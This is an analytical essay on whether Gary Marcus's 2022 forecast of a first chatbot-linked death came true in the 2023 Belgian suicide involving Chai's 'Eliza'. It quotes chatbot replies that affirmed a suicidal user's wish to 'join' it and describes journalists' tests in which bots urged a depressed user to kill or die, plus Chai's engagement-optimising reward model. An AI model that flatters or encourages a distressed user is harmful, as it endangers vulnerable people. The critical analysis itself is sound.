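# Gary Marcus's 2022 prediction of a chatbot-linked death and the Belgian case of 2023

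## What Marcus predicted in 2022, and on what grounds

In December 2022 WIRED published a short essay by Gary Marcus, *The Dark Risk of Large Language Models*, which ended by predicting that the first death publicly tied to a chatbot would come in 2023. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had talked with a chatbot for six weeks, and Marcus pointed to that death as the one he had foreseen. Whether he was right depends a good deal on exactly what he predicted.

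Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University, and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He has argued for years that companies release AI systems before the systems are reliable.

### Language models, companion apps and the Eliza effect

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Will AI make us crazy?* (2023) defines a chatbot broadly, as an application that mimics human conversation or writing, usually online. The chatbots that worried Marcus run on large language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can therefore write and converse. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire compare GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to a supercharged version of the autocomplete in an email program. Marcus likes the same comparison, and GZERO Media's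 *Is ChatGPT all it's cracked up to be?* repeats his phrase "autocomplete on steroids".

Prediction of this kind produces fluent text whether or not the text is true. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may well rate "Leila owns a cat" as likely, even if it is false.

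Companion apps, such as Chai, Replika and Character.AI, offer chatbots that play friends, partners or characters. People use them more for company than for information, so they may share troubles they would not type into a search engine.

The Eliza effect is people's tendency to credit a conversing program with understanding or feeling. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA used pattern-matching rules, not a language model, to turn what the user typed into replies, yet people confided in it. (The "Eliza" of the Belgian case, a character on the Chai app, shares only its name.) The effect can occur even when users know they are talking to software. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which people who knew this still gave more social responses to more human-like chatbots.

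### The argument

Marcus reasons in four steps. Language models fool people better than any earlier technology did. Nobody, including the companies that build them, knows how to control reliably what they produce. They are getting cheaper and more common, and his example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had just released for free. And almost no regulation governs their use, so that the law would step in, if at all, through product-liability suits after someone had come to harm. Put these together, he argues, and sooner or later a chatbot will give bad advice or break someone's heart, with fatal results. (Families have since brought lawsuits over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, as MPR News (2026) reports.)

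The four steps are a fair argument that such a death would happen eventually, but a much weaker one that it would happen in 2023. Marcus bases the date almost entirely on the third step, the expectation that a great many people would start using these systems within the year.

That expectation was bolder when Marcus wrote it than when WIRED printed it. By his own account, he wrote the passage in August 2022 for the magazine's list of predictions for 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Only Marcus's word establishes the August date, but the text is consistent with it. He calls GPT-3 the best-known language model, which would have been an odd description by late December, and his most recent examples date from that summer. He also does not mention ChatGPT, which he was discussing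 by 12 December in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022). So the boom in chatbot use counts as something he anticipated, though it was already under way when readers first saw the forecast.

### The evidence as it stood in 2022

Marcus relies on the case of Blake Lemoine to support his claim that the models fool people. In June 2022 Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, a language model the company was testing internally, was sentient. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google fired him in July for violating company policies and called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to Reuters' *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

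Marcus argues that if a trained engineer can come to believe a chatbot is conscious, so can a lay user. One man whom nearly all his colleagues contradicted is weak evidence of how common the error is, but Marcus's point has held up rather well. According to a later photo caption in *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022), many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious.

The claim that nobody can control the models has more evidence behind it, starting with a test at Nabla, a French health-technology company. Riera and colleagues at the company tried GPT-3 on medical tasks ranging from booking appointments to diagnosis. In a mock mental health session, a pretend patient asked whether to commit suicide, and the model replied that they should. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, no real patient was involved and the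 bot was never meant for production use. OpenAI's guidelines already classed medical diagnosis as an unsupported use.

The Nabla test is useful because Riera and colleagues compared GPT-3 with ELIZA, an older rule-based program. Whoever writes a rule-based program decides in advance everything it can output, so they can be certain that none of it is harmful, but nobody can give that assurance for GPT-3. Riera and colleagues also found that with the model's "temperature" turned up (a setting that lets more chance into the choice of words), the same prompt could yield two replies that contradicted each other. A single exchange therefore proves that GPT-3 could produce a harmful reply, but not whether it would do so one time in two or one time in ten thousand. They still saw a use for chatbots, and ended by suggesting that GPT-3 was nearly ready to relieve burnt-out doctors with some friendly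 chat.

Marcus also mentions a model built to give ethical advice that at first approved of genocide, as long as it made everybody happy. He does not name it, but he most likely means Delphi. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training Delphi on 1.7 million judgments by ordinary people about everyday situations. They built it to predict what people would say about an act, which is a narrower aim than Marcus's description suggests, and they acknowledge its biases and inconsistencies. On unseen test cases, it judged correctly 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3.

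That score is good, but it still supports Marcus's case. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. At the test's error rate, close to 300,000 of the answers would have been wrong, and people trying to trip up a system tend to give it harder inputs than those in a test set. Weidinger and colleagues add that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on the more accurate model.

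The Alexa example is weak evidence about language models. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant for a challenge, and it suggested touching a penny to a live plug. NY1's *Amazon makes fix after Alexa suggests 10-year-old insert penny into wall outlet* (2021) reports that her mother was in the room and the girl never tried it. Alexa was reading from a web page that, according to Narcity's *Alexa Challenged A Girl To Touch A Live Plug With A Penny*, was apparently warning people against the stunt. The search lost the context of what it found, which is a different fault from a language model inventing advice. The incident does show that a product already in millions of homes could pass dangerous advice to a child, and that Amazon fixed the problem only after a parent complained.

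Marcus then turns to a list of 21 risks from language models, drawn up by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They label each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Material harm from bad medical or legal information counts as observed, but their example is the Nabla test, so Marcus in effect uses the same evidence twice. Only the model's reply was observed in that test, and harm would depend on a patient taking the advice to heart. The risk closest to his prediction, that people who treat a chatbot as human-like will rely on it unsafely, is labelled "anticipated". Weidinger and colleagues illustrate it with an invented dialogue in which an anxious user asks for therapy and the chatbot passes itself off as a qualified practitioner. They wrote that there was little research on how people deal with powerful conversational systems, and they asked for more.

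Marcus's last piece of evidence is a forecasting contest. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had paid forecasters to predict how AI would score on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Marcus's summary is that AI was moving faster than people had expected by some measures, and slower on safety. The first half is clearly right. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that forecasters predicted a score of 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the result was 50.3 percent. The claim about safety rests on a single benchmark, which measures how well a program classifies small pictures that have been altered to mislead it. Progress there was "somewhat slower" than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying, but an image test is very little evidence of what a chatbot will write to a person in distress.

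The essay offers no particular evidence for the lack of regulation, and in 2022 it hardly needed any, since the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. A few months later, in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, Marcus still saw "little if any government regulation" of the most widely used chatbot.

None of these examples involves an ordinary user who was physically harmed. The patient was simulated, the girl was safe, and Lemoine lost his job. None involves a companion app either, although a chatbot that breaks someone's heart sounds more like a companion than a medical assistant. Marcus was extrapolating from near misses, assuming that with enough users a similar incident would end in a death. That is a reasonable way to think about a new hazard, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a death was in any given year.

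### What the wording commits him to

Marcus states the prediction twice, more strongly the second time. Early on he writes that in 2023 we "may well see" a first death by chatbot, and at the end he calls this a "confident prediction". He attaches no probability to either statement, and had the prediction failed, he could have pointed to either one. The choice would have affected his score. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If "may well" means 55 percent and "confident" means 90 percent, the first statement would have scored 0.30 and the second 0.81 had no such death come to light in 2023.

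Marcus opens the essay by predicting a murder by someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to kill, and then raises the possibility of a suicide. In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he later recalled predicting the first "chatbot-related death" in 2023, "perhaps by suicide". That recollection is accurate but omits the murder.

He also concedes from the start that causality will be hard to prove, so it helps to separate three forecasts that a reader could take from the essay.

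On the strongest reading, Marcus predicted that a chatbot would cause a death, meaning that without the conversation the person would not have died when they did. The phrase "death by chatbot" suggests this reading, as does his argument about bad advice and broken hearts. But Marcus also says that nobody will know for sure, so a forecast on these terms could come true or fail without anyone being able to show which.

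On the weakest reading, Marcus predicted only that someone would die after using a chatbot, which was close to certain. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's first 100 million users resembled the world's population, about 9,000 of them would die by suicide within a year whatever the software did. A prediction that this base rate alone would fulfil is not very informative. Marcus's opening scene is more specific, because in it the chatbot encourages the suicide.

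The remaining reading, stated in his final sentence, is that Marcus predicted a first death "publicly tied" to a chatbot. This requires a public report linking the two, whether or not the chatbot was to blame. The text best supports this reading, which also fits his concession about causality. The prediction is far easier to meet than one requiring proof of cause, since one report from anywhere in the world would be enough. It could still have failed, because within twelve months somebody had to find the conversations, the family had to be willing to talk, and a newspaper had to think the link worth printing.

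Even this version lacks a resolution criterion, which is a rule, ideally fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. Marcus does not say whether a relative, a reporter, a coroner or a court must tie the death to a chatbot. He also does not say whether the death itself must happen in 2023 or only be reported then. A death involving a simple rule-based bot would fit the word "chatbot" but have nothing to do with his argument about language models.

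Marcus could easily have settled all of this beforehand. Steinhardt's contest had a fixed date and a fixed measure for every question, and it needed them, because the 50.3 percent result in mathematics came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts were to be judged. Users of Manifold, a betting site for future events, write such rules routinely. Manifold's *Will there be at least one peer-reviewed study correlating AI usage* with mental illness by the end of 2028 requires only a correlation, not causation. JoeandSeth, in *OpenAI memory-using chatbot causes fatal domestic dispute by EOY2025?*, set out which family quarrels would count, named a known death that would not, and required credible news reports. Marcus was writing a magazine column, where nobody expects such rules, but one sentence would have been enough. He could have specified, for instance, that an established news organisation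 must report, before the end of 2023, a death to which a chatbot's messages may have contributed.

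## The Belgian death of 2023 and the evidence about the chatbot's part

Nearly everything publicly known about the Belgian man's death comes from one article, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023). It is an interview with his widow, published on 28 March, a few weeks after he died. The newspaper withheld the couple's names and called them Pierre and Claire.

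### Pierre's last two years

Pierre and Claire were in their thirties, well educated and comfortably off, with two young children. Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector and had started a doctorate with his employer's encouragement. His enthusiasm faded, the results of his latest publication disappointed him, and he put the thesis aside.

He turned to climate change instead. By Claire's account, he read everything he could find about it, became more and more anxious, and cut himself off from his family. He stopped believing that people could solve the problem and placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious. This happened over about two years.

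During a bad period about a year before he died, Claire pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe anything and, as Claire remembers it, told him he was "an original".

Pierre began talking to Eliza six weeks before his death. He told Claire that it was a chatbot made by an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. Soon he was typing on his phone or laptop morning and evening. She and her relatives learned what he and Eliza had written only after he died, when they found the conversations saved on his devices.

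### How the story reached the press

Claire's father had heard Mieke De Ketelaere say on the Flemish broadcaster VRT that technology companies should be more accountable. He wrote to De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics of AI at Vlerick Business School, about his son-in-law. She met the family, put them in touch with La Libre and sat in on the interview, according to Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. Claire wanted to protect her children from publicity, but also to warn other people.

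The VRT journalist Tim Verheyden (2023), in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, writes that two other newsrooms, VRT and the magazine Knack, had heard of the case weeks earlier but could not assess it objectively. Before a planned interview with Claire, VRT asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have been psychotic, or was taking medication that can affect behaviour. The intermediary, an AI expert, rejected the questions as intrusive and sensational because the aim was to prevent further deaths, not to examine this one. VRT did not do the interview.

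Anyone trying to judge the chatbot's part would need to know the man's medical history, which never became public. His family had no obligation to share it with reporters. La Libre writes that Claire and her parents avoided none of its questions, but it printed nothing about a diagnosis or medication.

### What each piece of evidence can show

The death itself is not in serious doubt. De Ketelaere and the reporters spoke with the family. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* reports that Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, also spoke with them the week before the interview appeared.

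The logs are the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote. La Libre's reporters read them and found that Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning, never contradicted him and seemed to feed his worries. The conversation started with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Later, when Pierre worried about his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. It told him that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". Claire says Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through AI.

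La Libre prints no reply from Eliza to that offer, and charges that the chatbot did nothing to prevent the death. Some other outlets went further. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) says the chatbot seemed to encourage the sacrifice, and Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) states that it encouraged Pierre to kill himself, citing the widow and her logs. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* keeps to La Libre's version, reporting that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

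In the last exchange, Eliza asked Pierre why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner, and then whether he still wanted to join Eliza. He said yes and asked for a hug. Verheyden thinks the excerpt shows at most that the chatbot did not stop him. That seems too generous, since a suicidal man could easily read the second question as an invitation. La Libre does not report how much time passed between this exchange and his death.

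In the same lines, Eliza referred to an earlier suicide attempt and asked whether Pierre had been thinking of the chatbot at the time. He said he had, and also mentioned having once been suicidal after a Bible verse that he took for a sign from Eliza. The reporters did not follow this up. If it is accurate, he had already been in danger during the six weeks. But language models readily invent a shared past, and Pierre may have been playing along, so the exchange cannot replace a medical record.

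La Libre also printed only a handful of lines from the chats. Chai's free plan allowed 70 messages a day, so even a user who never paid could have sent 2,940 in six weeks. La Libre presumably printed the worst passages. De Ketelaere gives some reassurance that they are not misleading on the main point. She told Lovens that when suicide came up, the conversation continued as if nothing had happened. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told the newspaper Le Soir that the logs included concrete exchanges about suicide, which is more than La Libre printed.

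Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive without Eliza. She lived with him, so she is a good witness to how he withdrew and how much time he spent typing. But she read the conversations only after his death, which makes her less able to judge whether he would have lived without the chatbot. Belga News Agency reports that she had been worried about his mental state before he started using Eliza.

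La Libre attributes the same feeling to a psychiatrist whom Pierre consulted from time to time, but it reports this opinion second-hand, without naming or quoting the psychiatrist. It also doesn't report whether the psychiatrist had read the logs or when the two last met. The date matters because a doctor who had examined Pierre both before and during the six weeks could be the most valuable witness.

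Pierre's visit to the emergency department shows that he was in trouble long before he found the chatbot. The doctor who saw him thought he needed no treatment, so the visit is not evidence that he was close to suicide at that point. Claire is the only source for the visit.

No coroner, prosecutor or court is known to have made a finding. After the interview appeared, Michel said it was essential to identify who bore responsibility. He set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's draft AI Act, according to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023). On 7 June he told a parliamentary committee that he had met the family and that their story had touched him deeply, according to the *Compte rendu intégral* (2023) of the Chambre des représentants de Belgique. He mentioned no judicial inquiry, but this proves little because he was answering a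 question about ChatGPT and privacy.

### What journalists found when they tried the app

De Standaard tested the app before Chai changed it. Its reporters created a character, "Shirley", and wrote to it as a depressed person. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times. It then suggested that the user resign from work, become a criminal and kill someone, and later wrote, "If you want to die, go ahead." The app showed no alarm and did not point the user to professional help, although most social networks by then did point users to such help.

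The reporters sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders. He answered that the bots "are meant to be friends", that nobody had intended any harm, and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning that urged users who mentioned suicide to contact a support organisation. He said it had been live since Monday, apparently the day before La Libre's report.

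William Beauchamp, his co-founder, told Vice that the team had worked "around the clock" on this feature from the moment it heard of the death. He compared it to the helpful text that Twitter and Instagram put under risky posts. In the example he gave, a user asked a bot called Emiko what it thought of suicide, and the answer came with a helpline.

Vice's reporters then tried the app and still obtained detailed and dangerous information about suicide. Their account of how hard this was varies slightly. They write at the start of their article that it happened "with very little prompting", but further down that they explicitly asked the bot for help in dying. They do not report whether the warning appeared beneath the answers. It may well have appeared, since a notice under a reply does not change the reply.

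Both tests show what the product could produce in the spring of 2023, and De Standaard's also shows that it lacked a basic safeguard at the time. They are much weaker evidence about Pierre's conversations, because reporters choose their prompts and print the worst answers, and neither outlet says how many attempts it made. De Standaard's reporters had also designed the character they tested.

### How Chai trained its chatbot to keep people talking

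Early coverage was confused about the technology. La Libre wrote that Eliza used ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times had to correct its article a day later. Eliza ran on Chai's adaptation of GPT-J, an open-source language model from EleutherAI. Chai's staff had described the adaptation that same month in Irvine, Boubert and colleagues' *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Their stated goal was a chatbot entertaining enough to make people stay longer and come back.

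Chai first fine-tuned the model, giving it a second, smaller round of training on selected text. The company used novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue had produced bland replies.

Next, Chai needed to know which replies users found engaging. Paying people to rate them would have been slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues used pseudo-labels, inferred from what users did. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. If that number was two, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation counted as engaging and the last two as failures. Another rule counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one. A third used the star ratings that the app sometimes prompted users to give.

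They used these labels to train a reward model, a second and much smaller model that estimates from the conversation how likely a reply is to engage the user. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, normally four, and the app displayed the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N selection.

Suppose a user writes that worry about the climate is keeping them awake. The drafts and scores below are invented. Each score is the estimated probability that the user will send two more messages and not ask for a different reply.

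| Draft reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Climate change is a long-term shift in the weather. | 0.35 |
| Try not to think about it. | 0.44 |
| You should talk to your doctor about your sleep. | 0.52 |
| I lie awake over it too. What frightens you most? | 0.81 |

The app shows the fourth reply. The calculation doesn't measure whether a reply is true or good for the reader. If the user had seen the third reply, put down the phone and called a doctor, that would have counted as a failure in the training data.

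Irvine and colleagues tested the method on live users. They randomly assigned people to the chatbot alone or with a reward model, and compared the average length of conversations, usually over a twelve-hour period. For retention, they split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and counted how many were using the app thirty days later. The best reward model raised that number by 30.3 percent, give or take 4.5 points. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 new users would have remained without the reward model, about 13 would remain with it.

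The paper's summary also gives an increase of up to 70 percent in conversation length, but the largest increase in the text describing individual experiments is about 54 percent, from combining a reward model with a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J. In the thirty-day test, the reward model with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8 percent. Training purely on whether people kept talking lengthened them more, by 23.6 percent, but improved retention much less, by 12.1 percent.

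Irvine and colleagues calculated these averages only from conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few extremely long ones made the mean unstable. On one day in October 2022, over 6,000 of about 531,000 conversations on the app (1.2 percent) ran to more than 500 messages. The tests therefore provide the least information about the app's heaviest users, who probably included Pierre.

It is not known whether this training caused Eliza's constant agreement. A reward model would learn to favour agreement if agreeing with people keeps them talking, but Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement. A language model without any reward model also tends to continue in the direction a conversation has already taken. Nobody has published which version of the chatbot Pierre used, or whether a reward model was selecting its replies. It is also uncertain which Eliza he talked to, because Eliza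 was the app's default bot but Vice found several others of that name, made by users.

Fine-tuning on fiction does offer a simple explanation for the outbursts in the logs that troubled De Ketelaere, such as "Oh, God no" and "Work sucks", because a model trained on novels will write lines like these without anybody's help. She told Lovens that somebody was evidently having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She then learned from the developers' online discussions that they could not type replies live, though they could import snippets of human dialogue and give a bot traits such as jealousy. She also placed these developers in "the dark web", which is hard to reconcile with a commercial app that De Standaard's reporters simply downloaded.

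Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice it would be inaccurate to hold the model supplied by EleutherAI responsible, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His co-founder Beauchamp described the product as a "model that they can love" for users, some of whom he said had asked to marry it. He called it a tragedy when people had a bad experience. Vice points out that ChatGPT and Google's Bard, by contrast, were trained not to present themselves as having emotions.

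### Chai's safety papers

In April 2023 Chai's researchers published an experiment on whether safer chatbots lose users (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*). They gave five versions of the GPT-J chatbot to separate groups of new users. A program that detects toxic language scored 10,000 replies from each version for safety.

| Version | Safety score | Change in 30-day retention |
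|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on novels | 50.5% | baseline |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then on users' suggested edits, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then on all suggested edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The previous version plus a safety filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of safety is good for business. The table partly supports this, since adding a filter to the least safe version raised retention. But even without the filter, that version kept more users than the safest one.

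The larger difficulty is their narrow definition of unsafe text. They list hate, sexual content and violence as categories for filtering the training text, but not self-harm, and the scoring program checks for toxic language. A tender message promising a suicidal man a life together in paradise contains no insult, threat or obscenity, so it could easily pass.

The June paper does include self-harm. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, describe screening every new character before release by feeding it thousands of past conversations and discarding it if a classifier flags its replies. They measure the whole platform's safety by the share of words in each day's conversations that appear on a list of unsafe terms. That share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they infer that the model is safe to deploy. Counting words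 is a poor test of safety, because a bot that talks someone out of suicide may use much the same vocabulary as one that encourages it.

The paper does not mention Pierre's death, but it states that Chai logs all conversations and keeps them on a private server. If the company was already doing so in early 2023, it may hold a complete copy of his six weeks of conversations with Eliza.

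## The dispute over whether the prediction came true

Within days of the news from Belgium, Marcus shared the newspaper story on Twitter with the comment "Can we stop pretending there are no risks", as Verheyden reports. A week or so later, in April 2023, he published a longer post in question-and-answer form, partly because some reactions on Twitter had struck him as callous.

In the post, Marcus is cautious about the chatbot's role in the death. He writes that a chatbot was "(arguably)" involved, that nobody can fully establish causality, and that the chatbot was not wholly responsible because the man was already vulnerable. Yet he also writes that he "predicted this specific scenario", which claims too much. His essay predicted this kind of event, but it put a murder first and a suicide second, and none of its examples involved a companion app.

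Marcus was just as cautious before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said that an open-source language model "seems to have played a role" in a person's decision to end their life, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). He quoted two of Eliza's questions and objected that the chatbot had never referred the man to human help. He later listed the forecast among his "on-target" predictions and said that it "came to pass", but repeated that causality was hard to prove.

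Some of his details differ from those in La Libre. He writes that the man talked to the chatbot "over a period of months", rather than six weeks, and that he died "not long after" chatting with it, although La Libre gives no interval. He also calls Pierre a patient and judges Eliza by what a competent psychiatrist would have asked. Vice points out that Chai did not market its app as a mental health service. None of this affects whether the forecast came true, but the comparison with a psychiatrist matters to the argument about cause.

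### Did the forecast come true as worded?

Marcus predicted that 2023 would bring the first death "publicly tied" to a chatbot. The public tie is the easiest part to confirm. A national newspaper linked the death to Eliza, and a member of the Belgian government called it a serious precedent. Nearly all the coverage goes back to a single interview, but Marcus's wording does not require independent confirmation.

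Claire's husband almost certainly died in 2023. She would not give the date of his death, but she had been a widow for only a few weeks when La Libre's report appeared in late March of that year.

Eliza ran on a language model, so the case fits Marcus's argument as well as his wording. Some reports got this wrong, including The Deep Dive's *Popular AI Chatbot Convinces Man to Commit Suicide Over Climate Change Worries*, which describes a program that picks keywords out of what the user types. That is roughly how Weizenbaum's ELIZA worked in the 1960s. If the Belgian chatbot had worked that way, the death would have had no bearing on what Marcus wrote about language models.

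It is harder to establish that the death was the first, because that requires ruling out earlier cases. No earlier death publicly tied to a chatbot is known, but chatbots on the companion app Replika had given dangerous advice. In 2021 one told an Italian journalist to kill someone, and another journalist got a Replika chatbot to advise him to end his life. De Standaard describes both incidents in an article that a user translated on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. Both journalists were testing the product, and neither came to harm.

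One commenter in the LessWrong thread wrote that a first case in 2023 was "the exact prediction" Marcus had made. Another thought that the death could settle one question on the betting site Manifold, and possibly a second. That would depend on the rules of each question, and Manifold's users draw the line in very different places:

- *Will an AI model kill, or be used by/enable a non-state actor*, a question about deaths of people from the United States before 2025, excludes cases in which a model convinces people to kill themselves. It includes cases in which a model convinces someone to kill another person. Under these rules, the murder in Marcus's essay could have counted but the suicide could not.
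- *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 deaths does allow for suicides, and gives a chatbot that convinces 100 people as an example. But the incident must be one that would not have happened without the AI. Leaving aside the numbers, nobody could show from the public evidence that Pierre's death meets that condition.

Marcus's forecast came true as worded, then, largely because he did not include a condition of this kind.

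Few published criticisms address the forecast itself. Verheyden, the VRT journalist, is the most substantial critic to have written under his own name, but he mentions Marcus only in passing. He criticizes the newspaper story, which he calls "just a little too simple", and his doubts are about what caused the death.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

The base rate matters for Chai too, since some of its users will die by suicide for reasons that have nothing to do with the app. Beauchamp, Chai's co-founder, told Vice that it had 5 million users. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate:

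5,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 500 deaths a year

500 × 42 / 365 ≈ 58 deaths in six weeks

Even if the app had no effect on anybody, about 58 of its users would die by suicide in a period as long as Pierre's conversations with Eliza.

The assumptions are rough, but correcting them would not bring the estimate of 58 down to zero. The 5 million probably include many people who tried the app once and left, and if only one in ten was still active, the estimate would fall to about 6. Age matters too, because suicide is rarer among teenagers than among older adults. But an app that offers company may attract lonely or distressed people, whose risk is higher than average.

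Timing alone proves little. Pierre was typing to Eliza morning and evening, so his death would probably have come within a day of a conversation whatever led to it. A LessWrong user who commented on Verheyden's article had the better idea of asking how much time passed between the encouraging messages and the death. A shorter gap makes it more likely that the messages mattered, but only if such messages were rare. If Eliza sent them every day, some would have come shortly before his death in any case.

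The calculation also doesn't show that the app was harmless. If using Chai raised the risk of suicide by a tenth, there would be about six extra deaths in six weeks. But a count that averages 58 typically varies by about eight in either direction by chance (the square root of 58 is 7.6), so even someone counting the deaths would not notice if the app had caused or prevented six.

The content of the logs is stronger evidence. Coincidence can explain why a user of the app died, but not why the chatbot told him they would live together in paradise and asked whether he still wanted to join it. Still, the logs do not prove that the chatbot influenced him. Many people talk to chatbots about suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week, according to MPR News. Eliza also agreed with almost everything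 Pierre wrote, so it would have agreed with his suicidal thoughts whether or not this influenced him.

There are more telling signs that the chatbot gave Pierre a reason to die that he did not have before. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet, and he wanted to join Eliza. Neither idea makes much sense without the chatbot. De Ketelaere, who had met the family, also told Lovens that Eliza explained to Pierre that he must separate his mind from his body.

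There is also evidence that Pierre might have found a reason to die without the chatbot. La Libre writes that he became convinced through Eliza that AI would save the planet, but by Claire's account he seems to have placed his hopes in AI before he found the app. He also took a Bible verse for a sign. De Standaard adds, without giving details, that he had a history of psychological difficulties.

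The logs make it likely that the chatbot contributed to Pierre's death, so Marcus's wording, that it "may have contributed", is if anything a little weak. Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive without the chatbot, but no one can demonstrate this from the logs or any other evidence.

Verheyden also asks whether we should expect a chatbot to stop someone from dying. He says it could at least refer people to suicide prevention services, a safeguard whose absence critics had complained about for some time. Whether a chatbot should prevent a death is a separate question from whether it caused one. Claire compares what happened with a life in which her husband never found Eliza, while Marcus compares Eliza with a competent professional, who would have seen the danger and urged immediate care. A chatbot could fall far short of a professional and still have left Pierre no worse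 off than without it. Marcus's comparison is therefore a good argument for safeguards, but not evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

### How bold was the forecast?

The base rate also makes the prediction look less risky. Suppose that the families of one in a hundred of the 500 Chai users who die each year find disturbing conversations with a chatbot, and that one in five of those families goes to a newspaper. Both fractions are invented, but they give an average of one public case a year (500 × 0.01 × 0.2). The chance of at least one such case in a given year would then be about 63 percent for this app alone.

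However, Replika had been on the market since 2017, and no death publicly tied to it had emerged. A publicly reported case evidently required somebody to think the conversations were news, as well as a large number of users. ChatGPT's popularity seems to have made such conversations more newsworthy. The television programme that prompted Claire's father to write to De Ketelaere was about ChatGPT's rapid rise. Marcus had expected the spread of chatbots to produce a death by exposing more people to them. In the Belgian case, their spread also made people readier to notice and report one, although the man had been using a chatbot other than ChatGPT.

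### Is a chatbot different from a novel?

Even if Eliza contributed to the death, the case may not show anything new about chatbots. A reader who agreed with Marcus's post asked in a comment what Eliza had done that Goethe had not. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) allegedly set off a wave of suicides. The reader wrote that people cannot help responding to plays and films either, so anyone who considers chatbots a new sort of menace needs to explain how their influence differs.

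Marcus had already responded in his post to the related point that people have also killed themselves after reading books or visiting chatrooms. He wrote that every life matters, that scale matters, and that the intimacy people develop with chatbots matters. He added that we don't give up on seatbelts just because some people die in cars anyway.

Intimacy is a better argument than scale for distinguishing a chatbot from a bestseller, which also reaches millions of people. Every reader of *Werther* gets the same text, and Goethe could not know who was reading it or in what state. Eliza's replies, however, depended on what Pierre had just typed, including that he wanted to die. A company whose software can respond to such a message can also program it to recognise one, so it is fair to expect more of the company than of a novelist.

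The closer comparison may be with another person. Marcello Ienca concludes in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023) that manipulation through AI does not differ in kind from manipulation between people, but that some features of the technology may make it better at getting past a person's defences. Michael Klenk, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in a letter to *The Economist* in May 2023 that generative AI is unique in its potential for manipulative influence at scale. The letter appears in TU Delft's *The ethical concerns associated with Large Language Models*. The two views are compatible, because people have long influenced each other through personal attention, but until recently nobody could give it to millions of people at once.

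### An unreliable model or a product built to engage

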